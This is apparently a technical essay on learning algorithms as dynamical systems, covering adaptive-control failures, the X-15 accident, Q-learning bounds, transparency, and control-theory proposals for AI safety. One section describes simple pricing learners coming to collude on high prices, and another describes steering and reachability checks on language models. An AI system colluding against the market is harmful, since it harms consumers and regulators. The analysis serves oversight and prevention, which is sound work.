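All these results assume that something other than the learner chooses the actions, or at least that the way of choosing them stays fixed. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gain while that gain is driving the plant. Take the plant

dx/dt = ax + u,

with an unknown constant a. Use the input u = −kx and let the gain grow by the rule dk/dt = gx², with g > 0. The gain rises as long as the state is away from zero. To prove that this works, let

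V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g).

Its derivative along the trajectories is

dV/dt = x·(a − k)·x + (k − a − 1)·x² = −x².

The number a appears in V but not in the controller, so the engineer can use the proof without knowing a. Since V never rises, x and k stay bounded. The total of x² over all time is at most the starting value of V, and x cannot change arbitrarily fast, so x must go to zero.

The proof does not guarantee that k converges to a + 1 or any other particular value. Dividing one differential equation by the other shows that g·x² + (k − a)² is constant, so the trajectories are half-ellipses, or half-circles when g = 1. The trajectories starting from k = 0 with a = 1 and g = 1 are as follows.

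| Start x | Largest x on the way | Final gain k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 2.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 11.05 |

A state that starts at 0.01 grows a hundredfold before the gain is high enough to stop it, because a small x provides too little information to correct k quickly. The theorem allows this growth, since V starts at 2 even when x is almost zero. Raising g to 100 limits the peak to about 0.1, but the gain then settles at 11 instead of 2.4 when x starts at 1. Every gain above a stabilises this plant, so learning can stop at any of them, and the starting state determines which. Achieving low regret in LQR requires extra inputs to address the same lack of information.

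### Noise, drift and the counterexample of Rohrs

If persistent noise acts on the plant, the state no longer settles at zero, and k keeps rising because x² stays positive on average. For random noise of intensity s², the average of x² at a given gain k is s²/(2(k − a)), so (k − a)² grows by about g·s² per unit of time. With g = 1 and s² = 0.01, k exceeds a by about 10 after 10,000 time units and by about 100 after a million.

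For the plant as written, the drift improves performance, because a higher gain holds the state closer to zero. But real motors do not respond instantly. Suppose the command passes through two lags of 0.05 time units each before it reaches the plant. With a = 1, the loop is then stable only for constant gains between 1 and 36.1. The drifting gain reaches the upper limit after roughly 120,000 time units, and for most of that time the controller appears to improve.

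In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues demonstrated failures of this kind in the adaptive laws of their day. Those laws had proofs of global stability from the late 1970s, but the proofs assumed no disturbances and a known relative degree (roughly the number of lags between input and output).

Their main example is a plant that the designer takes to be dy/dt = −y + 2u. The real one also has a pair of fast, well-damped modes. The controller is u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the reference signal, and it should make y behave like the output of a simple model, dy/dt = −3y + 3r. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to its own signal times the tracking error. They simulated several cases:

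| Reference r | Disturbance on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0·sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5·sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5·sin 8t | Gain drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | Gain drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the fast modes delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections have the wrong sign and adaptation amplifies the oscillation it should remove. An engineer can prevent the reference signal from causing this by keeping high frequencies out of it.

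The drift at other frequencies is harder to avoid. The disturbance appears in both the measured output and the tracking error, and the product of these two matching sine waves has a nonzero average, which pushes the gains steadily in one direction. A constant reference does not counteract this drift, because the steady output is correct whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. Gains of −10 and 10.5 therefore give the same steady output as the intended −1 and 1.5. The standard stability test, applied to their plant, shows that the loop becomes unstable when k_y passes −17. In their simulation, the output seemed to have settled into a small oscillation while k_y was still drifting toward that value. A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure, and halving the disturbance quadruples the time it takes.

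The simulations were designed to violate the theorems' assumptions, so they do not contradict the theorems. Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical plant also violates those assumptions, and in 1983 they concluded that engineers could not use these algorithms with confidence. In the milder journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), they recommended considering the algorithms only where a known stable backup controller or another safety net can guarantee stability.

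### Dead zones, leakage, projection and excitation

Control engineers answered with changes to the adaptation law, and the scalar example shows what each one costs.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. Suppose the gain k rises only when |x| exceeds 0.1, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.5. The state eventually stays within 0.5/(k − a). With a = 1, this bound falls below 0.1 once k passes 6, so adaptation stops soon after that at the latest, unless a large starting error has already pushed k higher. The controller no longer adapts to remove errors below 0.1, and the designer needs a bound on the disturbance to choose the threshold. Noise with occasional very large values still raises the gain, but more slowly.

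Leakage pulls the gain back towards zero, as in dk/dt = gx² − 0.01k. This stops the gain from drifting away under small noise, but it also lowers the gain when there is no noise. For a = g = 1, the only stable equilibria have k = 1 and |x| = 0.1, so x no longer converges to zero. If the gain leaks below 1 while x is tiny, x has to grow again before the controller recovers, which produces occasional bursts.

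Projection keeps k inside a range chosen in advance. If a is known to lie between 1 and 5, a cap of 20 is high enough for the Lyapunov proof, which needs only a + 1 ≤ 20, and low enough to keep the loop with lags stable at the cap. This is the most convincing repair when the designer has such a range, because it has no drawback in the ideal case. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states are all measured.

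Persistent excitation means keeping the reference varied enough to determine all the gains. It makes the ideal adaptive loop exponentially stable, which lets the loop tolerate some model error and disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues warn that the tolerated amount may be extremely small, and that the variation has to be mostly at low frequencies because high frequencies excite the fast modes. In his commentary on the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström explains the benefit geometrically. A constant reference leaves a line of equilibria along which the gains can drift, while a sinusoidal reference reduces that line to a point. Excitation would not help the scalar law dk/dt = gx², because its gain can never decrease.

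Åström also suggests monitoring the signals and switching adaptation off when they carry too little information, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". That is probably the easiest advice to apply to a neural controller that learns while in use, although it is harder to measure how informative the data are with thousands of weights than with two gains.

### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, died. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, this aircraft was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. NASA's engineering review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describes the loss as the only fatal flight accident of a vehicle with such a system.

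According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the X-15 accident began with an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, and the adaptive control system, which had worked on earlier flights, contributed to it. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the original controller, the MH-96, and then designed an adaptive controller with a stability proof.

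The accident shows that an adaptive controller with a good flight record can still behave badly after a fault elsewhere in the aircraft. It does not confirm the counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues, because the evidence above does not identify their slow parameter drift as the cause. NASA's later design for the Space Launch System rocket includes an adaptive controller that borrows from the X-15's.

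### A bound that holds while the learner runs

The proof for dk/dt = gx² covers plant and learner together at every moment, but it needs a plant of known form. Lee's analysis of Q-learning needs no model of the plant, and it bounds the expected error after any number of updates, not just in the limit. With a constant step α, the largest error in the table satisfies

expected error after k updates ≤ noise floor + K·β^k·(starting error) + c·α·k·β^(k−1)·(starting error).

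K and c are constants, the rate β can be any number strictly between the joint spectral radius and 1, and the noise floor is proportional to √α. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, independent samples and a positive chance of sampling every state and action. A second version covers a single continuous run, provided the effect of the plant's starting state decays at a geometric rate. The slower this decay, the higher the noise floor in that version.

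Lee tested the rate on the two-state problem, where the reward is 1 for the good action and −9 for the bad one, and plotted averages over 20 runs at α = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 alongside the two predicted rates. Every curve is scaled to start at 1, so the plots compare only the rates. The theorem's bound on the error itself is too loose for a useful comparison. With the test's numbers, its noise floor is about 290,000 at α = 0.3, while the starting error is 10. For a single run with both actions equally likely, the floor is about 100 million. Lowering the first floor below the starting error would require α under 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and halving the starting error would then take more than 100 billion updates.

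In the test, the error never exceeds 10 and goes to zero, because both states have the same value and every update is zero once the table is correct. Like the certainty-equivalence bound for LQR, the theorem is best read as a proof of the rate. Lee does not claim that it improves on existing bounds in every problem.

A simpler result in the same paper is more useful during operation. If R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty, no table entry exceeds in magnitude the larger of R_max/(1 − γ) and the largest starting magnitude in the table. This bound holds at every step of every run, not just on average, for any α between 0 and 1. In the test it is 90. Q-learning with a table therefore cannot diverge as the single weight with features 1 and 2 did.

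Both results are about the table, not the plant. The acting policy stays fixed, so the learner's estimates never affect the motor. If the learner starts to act on its estimates, the shares in D change with the table, and the theorem no longer applies as stated. The plant then needs its own guarantee, such as the cap on the learned input that kept policy A's state within 1.5 of the target whatever the network's output.

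## Does describing learning as a dynamical system make it transparent?

The previous two sections wrote learning rules as dynamical systems, with some impressive results. Smooth equations followed the oscillating weights of small networks, and a few lines of algebra showed why an off-policy learner can diverge. One might conclude that the description makes learning transparent. The argument has three steps:

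1. A learning algorithm has a state (its parameters), an update law and inputs (its data), so it is a dynamical system.
2. Engineers can analyse a dynamical system for its equilibria, its stability and its response to disturbances.
3. From that analysis an overseer can work out what the learner will do and what would change it.

The first step is true of almost any program that runs in a loop, so it provides little support on its own. The second step gets harder as the system grows. The third is ambiguous, because "what the learner will do" can mean either how training will go or how the finished controller will behave.

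### One calculation written in two ways

Control engineers make the broadest case for describing learning as a dynamical system. Many modern algorithms take in data as it arrives, have to stop early, and influence the system that supplies the data. In the opinion paper *Towards a Systems Theory of Algorithms*, Dörfler, He and colleagues (2024) propose treating such algorithms as open dynamical systems, meaning systems with inputs and outputs, rather than as isolated pieces of code that receive a batch of data, run until they finish and return an answer.

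Their simplest example is estimating a fixed quantity from noisy measurements. Least squares collects all the measurements and computes the best estimate at once. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate and its variance, and updates both after each measurement. If the prior guess is 0 and both the prior and the noise have variance 1, least squares gives

estimate = (sum of the n measurements)/(n + 1),

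and the filter computes

estimate(i) = estimate(i−1) + [y(i) − estimate(i−1)]/(i + 1),

where y(i) is the i-th measurement. After n measurements the two results are identical.

The second form makes some questions easier to ask, such as what happens if the quantity jumps by 1 after 99 measurements. By then each new measurement corrects only about 1% of the discrepancy, so the filter needs another 100 measurements to cover half the jump. Its variance keeps falling, as if the estimate were improving, because the variance formula does not contain the measurements. An engineer who notices this can change the update law to allow for a random drift of variance 1/90 per step. The correction then levels off at 10%, and the estimate covers half the jump within seven measurements. The slow response also follows from the batch formula, but few people would look for it there.

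The description can also explain what a term in an algorithm is for. To keep x equal to 1 while minimising some cost, a standard method adds a multiplier λ that accumulates the constraint error, and a penalty of strength ρ on that error. With no other cost, the method is

dx/dt = −λ − ρ(x − 1), dλ/dt = x − 1.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with ρ as the friction. Without the penalty, x oscillates around 1 forever. Dörfler and colleagues identify the two terms as the integral and proportional parts of a PI controller, the most common controller in industry.

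Their other successes include internet congestion control, which researchers analysed as an optimisation algorithm spread over the whole network, and model predictive control with an optimiser stopped before it converges. Analysing the plant and this optimiser as one loop shows that a fixed number of optimiser steps per sample can preserve stability. Dörfler and colleagues acknowledge that most of these examples have only one or two interacting parts. They also wrote in 2024 that the theory covered only static settings for learners whose predictions alter their own future data.

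### Four senses of transparency

"Transparent" can mean that people can access the update rule, predict the course of training, explain the learned function, or have assurance about behaviour. Even a learner with two weights can be transparent in some of these senses but not others.

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k) again, and give it two sensors that both measure x. The controller is u = −(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the readings. It learns by imitating an expert who applies u = −1.5x, and both sensors work throughout training. If the average of x² in the data is 1, gradient descent on half the mean squared error gives

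w₁ ← w₁ − η(w₁ + w₂ − 1.5)

w₂ ← w₂ − η(w₁ + w₂ − 1.5).

Both weights change by the same amount, so their difference stays constant while their sum approaches 1.5. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.75, 0.75), while training from (−1, 1) ends at (−0.25, 1.75). The two runs have the same loss at every step, and both final controllers bring the plant to zero in one step. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the state still shrinks by a quarter per step under the first controller but grows by 75% per step under the second.

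| Sense of transparency | Question | Answer for this learner |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the update rule | How do the weights change? | By the two lines above |
| Prediction of training | How fast will the loss fall? | Each step multiplies the error in the sum by 1 − 2η |
| Explanation of the learned function | Why these weights? | The data fix their sum, the starting point fixes their difference |
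| Assurance about behaviour | Is the loop stable if sensor 2 fails? | Only if w₁ is between 0.5 and 2.5 |

Here we can answer all four questions from the dynamical description, so the argument succeeds. But someone had to think of the sensor failure and then look at the difference between the weights. The training loss does not show that this difference matters.

Large networks also pass the first test, since gradient descent can be written on one line for them too. An engineer with that line, the data and the random seed can repeat the training run, which is useful for an investigation. But the engineer can't use the rule to tell a good controller from a bad one, because the same rule produced both.

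The central flows of Cohen and colleagues are more useful for explaining a training run than for predicting it, because simulating them takes more compute than the training itself.

Explaining the learned function is harder still. An equilibrium analysis shows where training can stop, and in the two-sensor example it can stop anywhere on a line. A network with far more weights than its data can determine has a huge set of equilibria. We can know that the weights have reached one of them without knowing how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

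Assurance depends least on the other three. A verifier checks a finished controller without any record of its training, and a recurrent equilibrium network is stable for every setting of its weights. An engineer can therefore be sure that a learned controller is stable without understanding how it learned. Conversely, someone can predict the loss of the two-sensor learner perfectly and still miss the instability.

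### Proposals for AI systems in general

Two recent papers extend the control view beyond controllers. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) treat the statistical relation between a system's inputs and outputs as its state, regardless of architecture. In their scheme, "data control", they sort AI systems by whether this relation is fixed, varies with the current input, or depends on an internal memory, and they define three properties. A robust system keeps the same relation across a stated range of circumstances, such as sensor noise. A sensitive system changes the relation by a stated amount when it should, for example when a child on the pavement starts to move. Stability applies only to systems with memory, and requires that, between disturbances, the change in the relation from one step to the next never grows.

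They measure that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, and treat it as a Lyapunov function. This does not work as stated. If a system's output is normally distributed with variance 1 and its average rises by 1 at every step, the divergence between successive steps is always 1/2. The condition holds because the divergence never grows, yet the output drifts to infinity. Even a strictly falling divergence is not enough. If the average rises by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, the divergence falls at every step, but the average still grows without bound. A usable definition would have to measure the distance to a fixed target relation, as Lyapunov's theorem does with an equilibrium.

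A smaller problem is that the robustness definition requires exactly the same relation in all permitted circumstances. Almost any network responds slightly differently to slightly different noise, so a practical test needs a tolerance. Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the properties with tables of automated driving tasks and sketch monitoring systems, but they don't test those systems experimentally. They show what a common vocabulary might look like but have not yet used it to certify anything.

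*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes generative models, which produce text, images or actions, as four nested loops. The innermost loop runs along the sequence of tokens, the small units the model splits its input into. The second runs through the network's layers, the third through the steps that build up an output, and the outermost through exchanges with users or the world. Weight updates during training form a fifth, slower process.

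They support this with results from earlier papers. One method controls a feature of the output, such as negative sentiment, while the model runs:

1. Fit a linear formula that estimates the feature from the activations, the numbers inside a layer.
2. Choose a permitted range for the estimate.
3. At each layer, if the estimate is outside the range, make the smallest change to the activations that brings it back.

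The third step has an exact formula and needs no retraining. It made text from the language model Llama-3-8B less negative while keeping it about as natural, and it slowed a simulated robot's movements without lowering its success rate. The guarantee covers only the linear formula's estimate of the feature at that layer, so how well the step controls the feature itself depends on how accurate that estimate is.

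Another method samples dialogues to find which outputs a user can steer a model towards. With feedback but no examples, five turns of dialogue could bring the model Gemma3-4B to barely half of the range between informal and formal text. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the rest as certified unreachable, which is too strong. If the range is divided into ten cells, their formula implies that 104 sampled dialogues will find, with 95% confidence, every cell that at least 5% of such dialogues reach. But 99 times in 100, that sample would miss a cell that only one dialogue in 10,000 reaches. The estimate is therefore useful for judging what ordinary users can achieve, but of little use for judging what a determined attacker could.

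The single controller to coordinate all four loops, the certification of whole systems and the oversight of autonomous agents are still proposals. Amo Alonso and Pavone also do not promise transparency. They write that the dynamics through the layers are usually too large and nonlinear to predict by inspection, and they borrow the idea from control engineering that "a system's behavior can be governed without being fully understood". This is an argument for using feedback in place of understanding, and it supports only the fourth sense of transparency.

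### Cycles and chaos among several learners

The description has explained behaviour most convincingly in small systems where several learners interact. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. In a standard smooth model of learning, each player shifts towards the choice that currently pays more:

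dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2)

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(4p − 2).

The product p(1 − p)·q(1 − q) stays constant along every trajectory, so the players' strategies circle the equilibrium at p = q = 1/2 forever. From p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the first player's p swings between 0.9 and 0.1. Against an opponent who favoured one side and never changed, either learner would settle on the best reply. The cycle arises from the interaction between the two learners, so studying one alone would not reveal it.

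In 2019 Barfuss, Donges and Kurths derived equations of this kind for Q-learning and two related methods, in games where conditions change as the players act. The learners' behavior settled, cycled or became chaotic, depending on the game and the settings. The derivation assumes that the players interact very many times between updates, so that chance averages out, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates after every step. In the chaotic cases, even exact equations allow only short-term forecasts.

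### Pricing algorithms that come to collude

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms may keep prices high without agreement between firms. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found a mechanism that lets simple learning algorithms do this, and studied it first in a small game. Two players each have 2 dollars and choose whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally.

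| | Other player invests | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 2g | g |
| Hold back | 2 + g | 2 |

A player gets a higher payoff by holding back, whatever the other player does, but both do better if both invest than if both hold back. Investing therefore corresponds to keeping prices high. Each player is a Q-learner that stores one estimate per action. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. It does not store the other player's moves, so it cannot punish that player for holding back.

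In simulations with ε = 0.1, the learners held back when g was small. When g was large, they invested most of the time, with short and irregular spells of holding back. The cause is that a learner updates only the estimate of the action it takes:

1. While both invest, each learner's estimate for investing reflects the good payoff 2g.
2. An occasional random trial of holding back pays even more, 2 + g, so the estimate for holding back slowly rises above the other.
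3. One learner switches, and the other soon follows. Holding back now pays only 2, and its estimate falls quickly because both learners keep choosing it.
4. The estimate for investing hardly changes, because they rarely try it. It still reflects the time when both invested, so both return to investing.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. To analyse it, they let the updates become small and frequent, which replaces the random process with a smooth flow. The flow switches between two linear laws, depending on which action has the higher estimate. Where both laws push towards the boundary between them, the state stays on the boundary and the learners divide their time between the two actions. Such a resting point exists only if ε is below

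1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The table gives this threshold and the predicted share of time that investing is the preferred action, calculated from their formulas for ε = 0.1.

| Growth factor g | Exploration threshold | Share of time investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5% | None |
| 1.2 | 18.4% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 42.3% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 66.7% | 99% |

The predicted shares match the simulations closely. Some starting estimates still lead to permanent holding back, even below the threshold.

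The analysis also shows that more exploration would stop the collusion, but at g = 1.8 the learners would have to act at random two thirds of the time. A better remedy is to update both estimates at the same speed, for instance by telling each learner what the action it didn't take would have earned. The estimate for investing then falls towards g while both hold back, so it no longer restarts the cycle. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners of this type avoid the collusion, and they apply the same mechanism to price setting and to auctions for advertising keywords.

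This is the third step of the transparency argument at its best, because an overseer learns both why the behaviour arises and how to prevent it. An overseer who searched for messages or retaliation would have found neither. But the proof for the game assumes that both learners start with identical estimates. Without that assumption, the flow has four dimensions and can be chaotic, although it tends to stay near a similar resting point. Each learner also stores only two numbers. A commercial pricing system may use a neural network, price many products and keep a record of competitors' prices, and nobody can yet draw the flow of such a system.

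### The same description as an argument for opacity

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) start from the first step of the argument but reach the opposite conclusion. They distinguish prediction opacity (not knowing why a network gives a particular output) from learning opacity (not understanding how its weights evolve in training). Even a network's designers, who have complete access to the training process, face learning opacity. Stein and Raidl attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature.

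Training is sensitive to its starting point. Researchers draw the initial weights at random, and the spread of that distribution alone can determine whether training converges. In one comparison, changing the spread changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. Practitioners often find good settings by trial and error.

The second is feedback. Every weight influences the gradient, which determines the next change in every weight. Researchers have found no tractable formula for the path of the weights in realistic networks, so they rely on experiments, which have their own weaknesses, such as set-ups that favour the result the experimenters hope for.

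The third property is dependence on the data, including their order. Stein and Raidl add that they know of no study testing whether an explanation of training found on one data set also holds on others. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing any of the three properties would change how networks learn.

The three properties are real, but they do not by themselves make a system opaque. The adaptive controller with dk/dt = gx² has all of them, since its gain and its plant act on each other and its final gain depends on the starting state and on disturbances. Yet its Lyapunov proof covers every starting state when there are no disturbances. The proof needs no formula for the trajectories, so the lack of such a formula for networks does not by itself make them opaque either. Large networks differ from this controller because nobody has found a comparable Lyapunov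 function for the properties people care about.

Some of the evidence, however, suggests that a mathematical account of learning can show very specifically what would change the learner, at least in a restricted setting. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which an invisible change to a single training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could foresee this effect by looking at the image, but Koh and Liang had calculated the change using an estimate of how altering a training image would shift the trained weights. They trained only the last layer of the network, which makes such estimates much more reliable than they would be for a whole network.

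### Predicting averages without the details

The main reply to Stein and Raidl is that a coarse quantity can be predictable when the details are not. They partly accept this, since they call the search for the right level of detail promising. One example is the logistic map x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n)), which they use to illustrate sensitivity. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53, while 0.52 leads to 0.996, so a small error in the starting value can make a long forecast of x badly wrong. Still, for almost every starting value, x spends 20.5% of its time above 0.9 in the long run and averages exactly 1/2. Similarly, the players in matching pennies never settle, but each shows heads half the time on average over a full cycle.

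Similar reasoning works for some features of real training. One example is the spread of the initial weights in a deep ReLU network. If each layer has n inputs and the weights have variance 1/n, every layer halves the mean square of the signal, because a ReLU unit discards half of a symmetric input. After 30 layers, only about a billionth remains. A variance of 2/n keeps the mean square constant. Kaiming He and colleagues derived the larger value from this calculation in 2015. They also ran the comparison in which training converged with one spread and failed with the other. Theory therefore explains why training is sensitive to the spread without tracking individual weights.

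The final loss of a large training run can be predictable too. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. The forecast shows that training has regularities at a coarse level, but the dynamical description contributed little to finding them, because the forecast did not come from an analysis of the update law.

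These successes weaken the claim that learning opacity is irreducible in general. They explain less about the learned function, because a coarse quantity helps only if it determines the behaviour in question. In the two-sensor example, the loss is perfectly predictable but irrelevant to the sensor failure, whose outcome depends on the difference between the weights, an equally simple quantity. For a neural controller near its target, the quantity that matters is the network's slope at the equilibrium, and an engineer could track the resulting eigenvalues throughout training. Nobody has a comparably short list of numbers that determines the controller's behaviour further from the target.

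Averages also hide rare events. A correct forecast of a walking robot's mean reward would not identify the few starting positions from which the robot falls. An overseer concerned about those falls needs a statement about every state in a region, which a better model of the training process does not provide.
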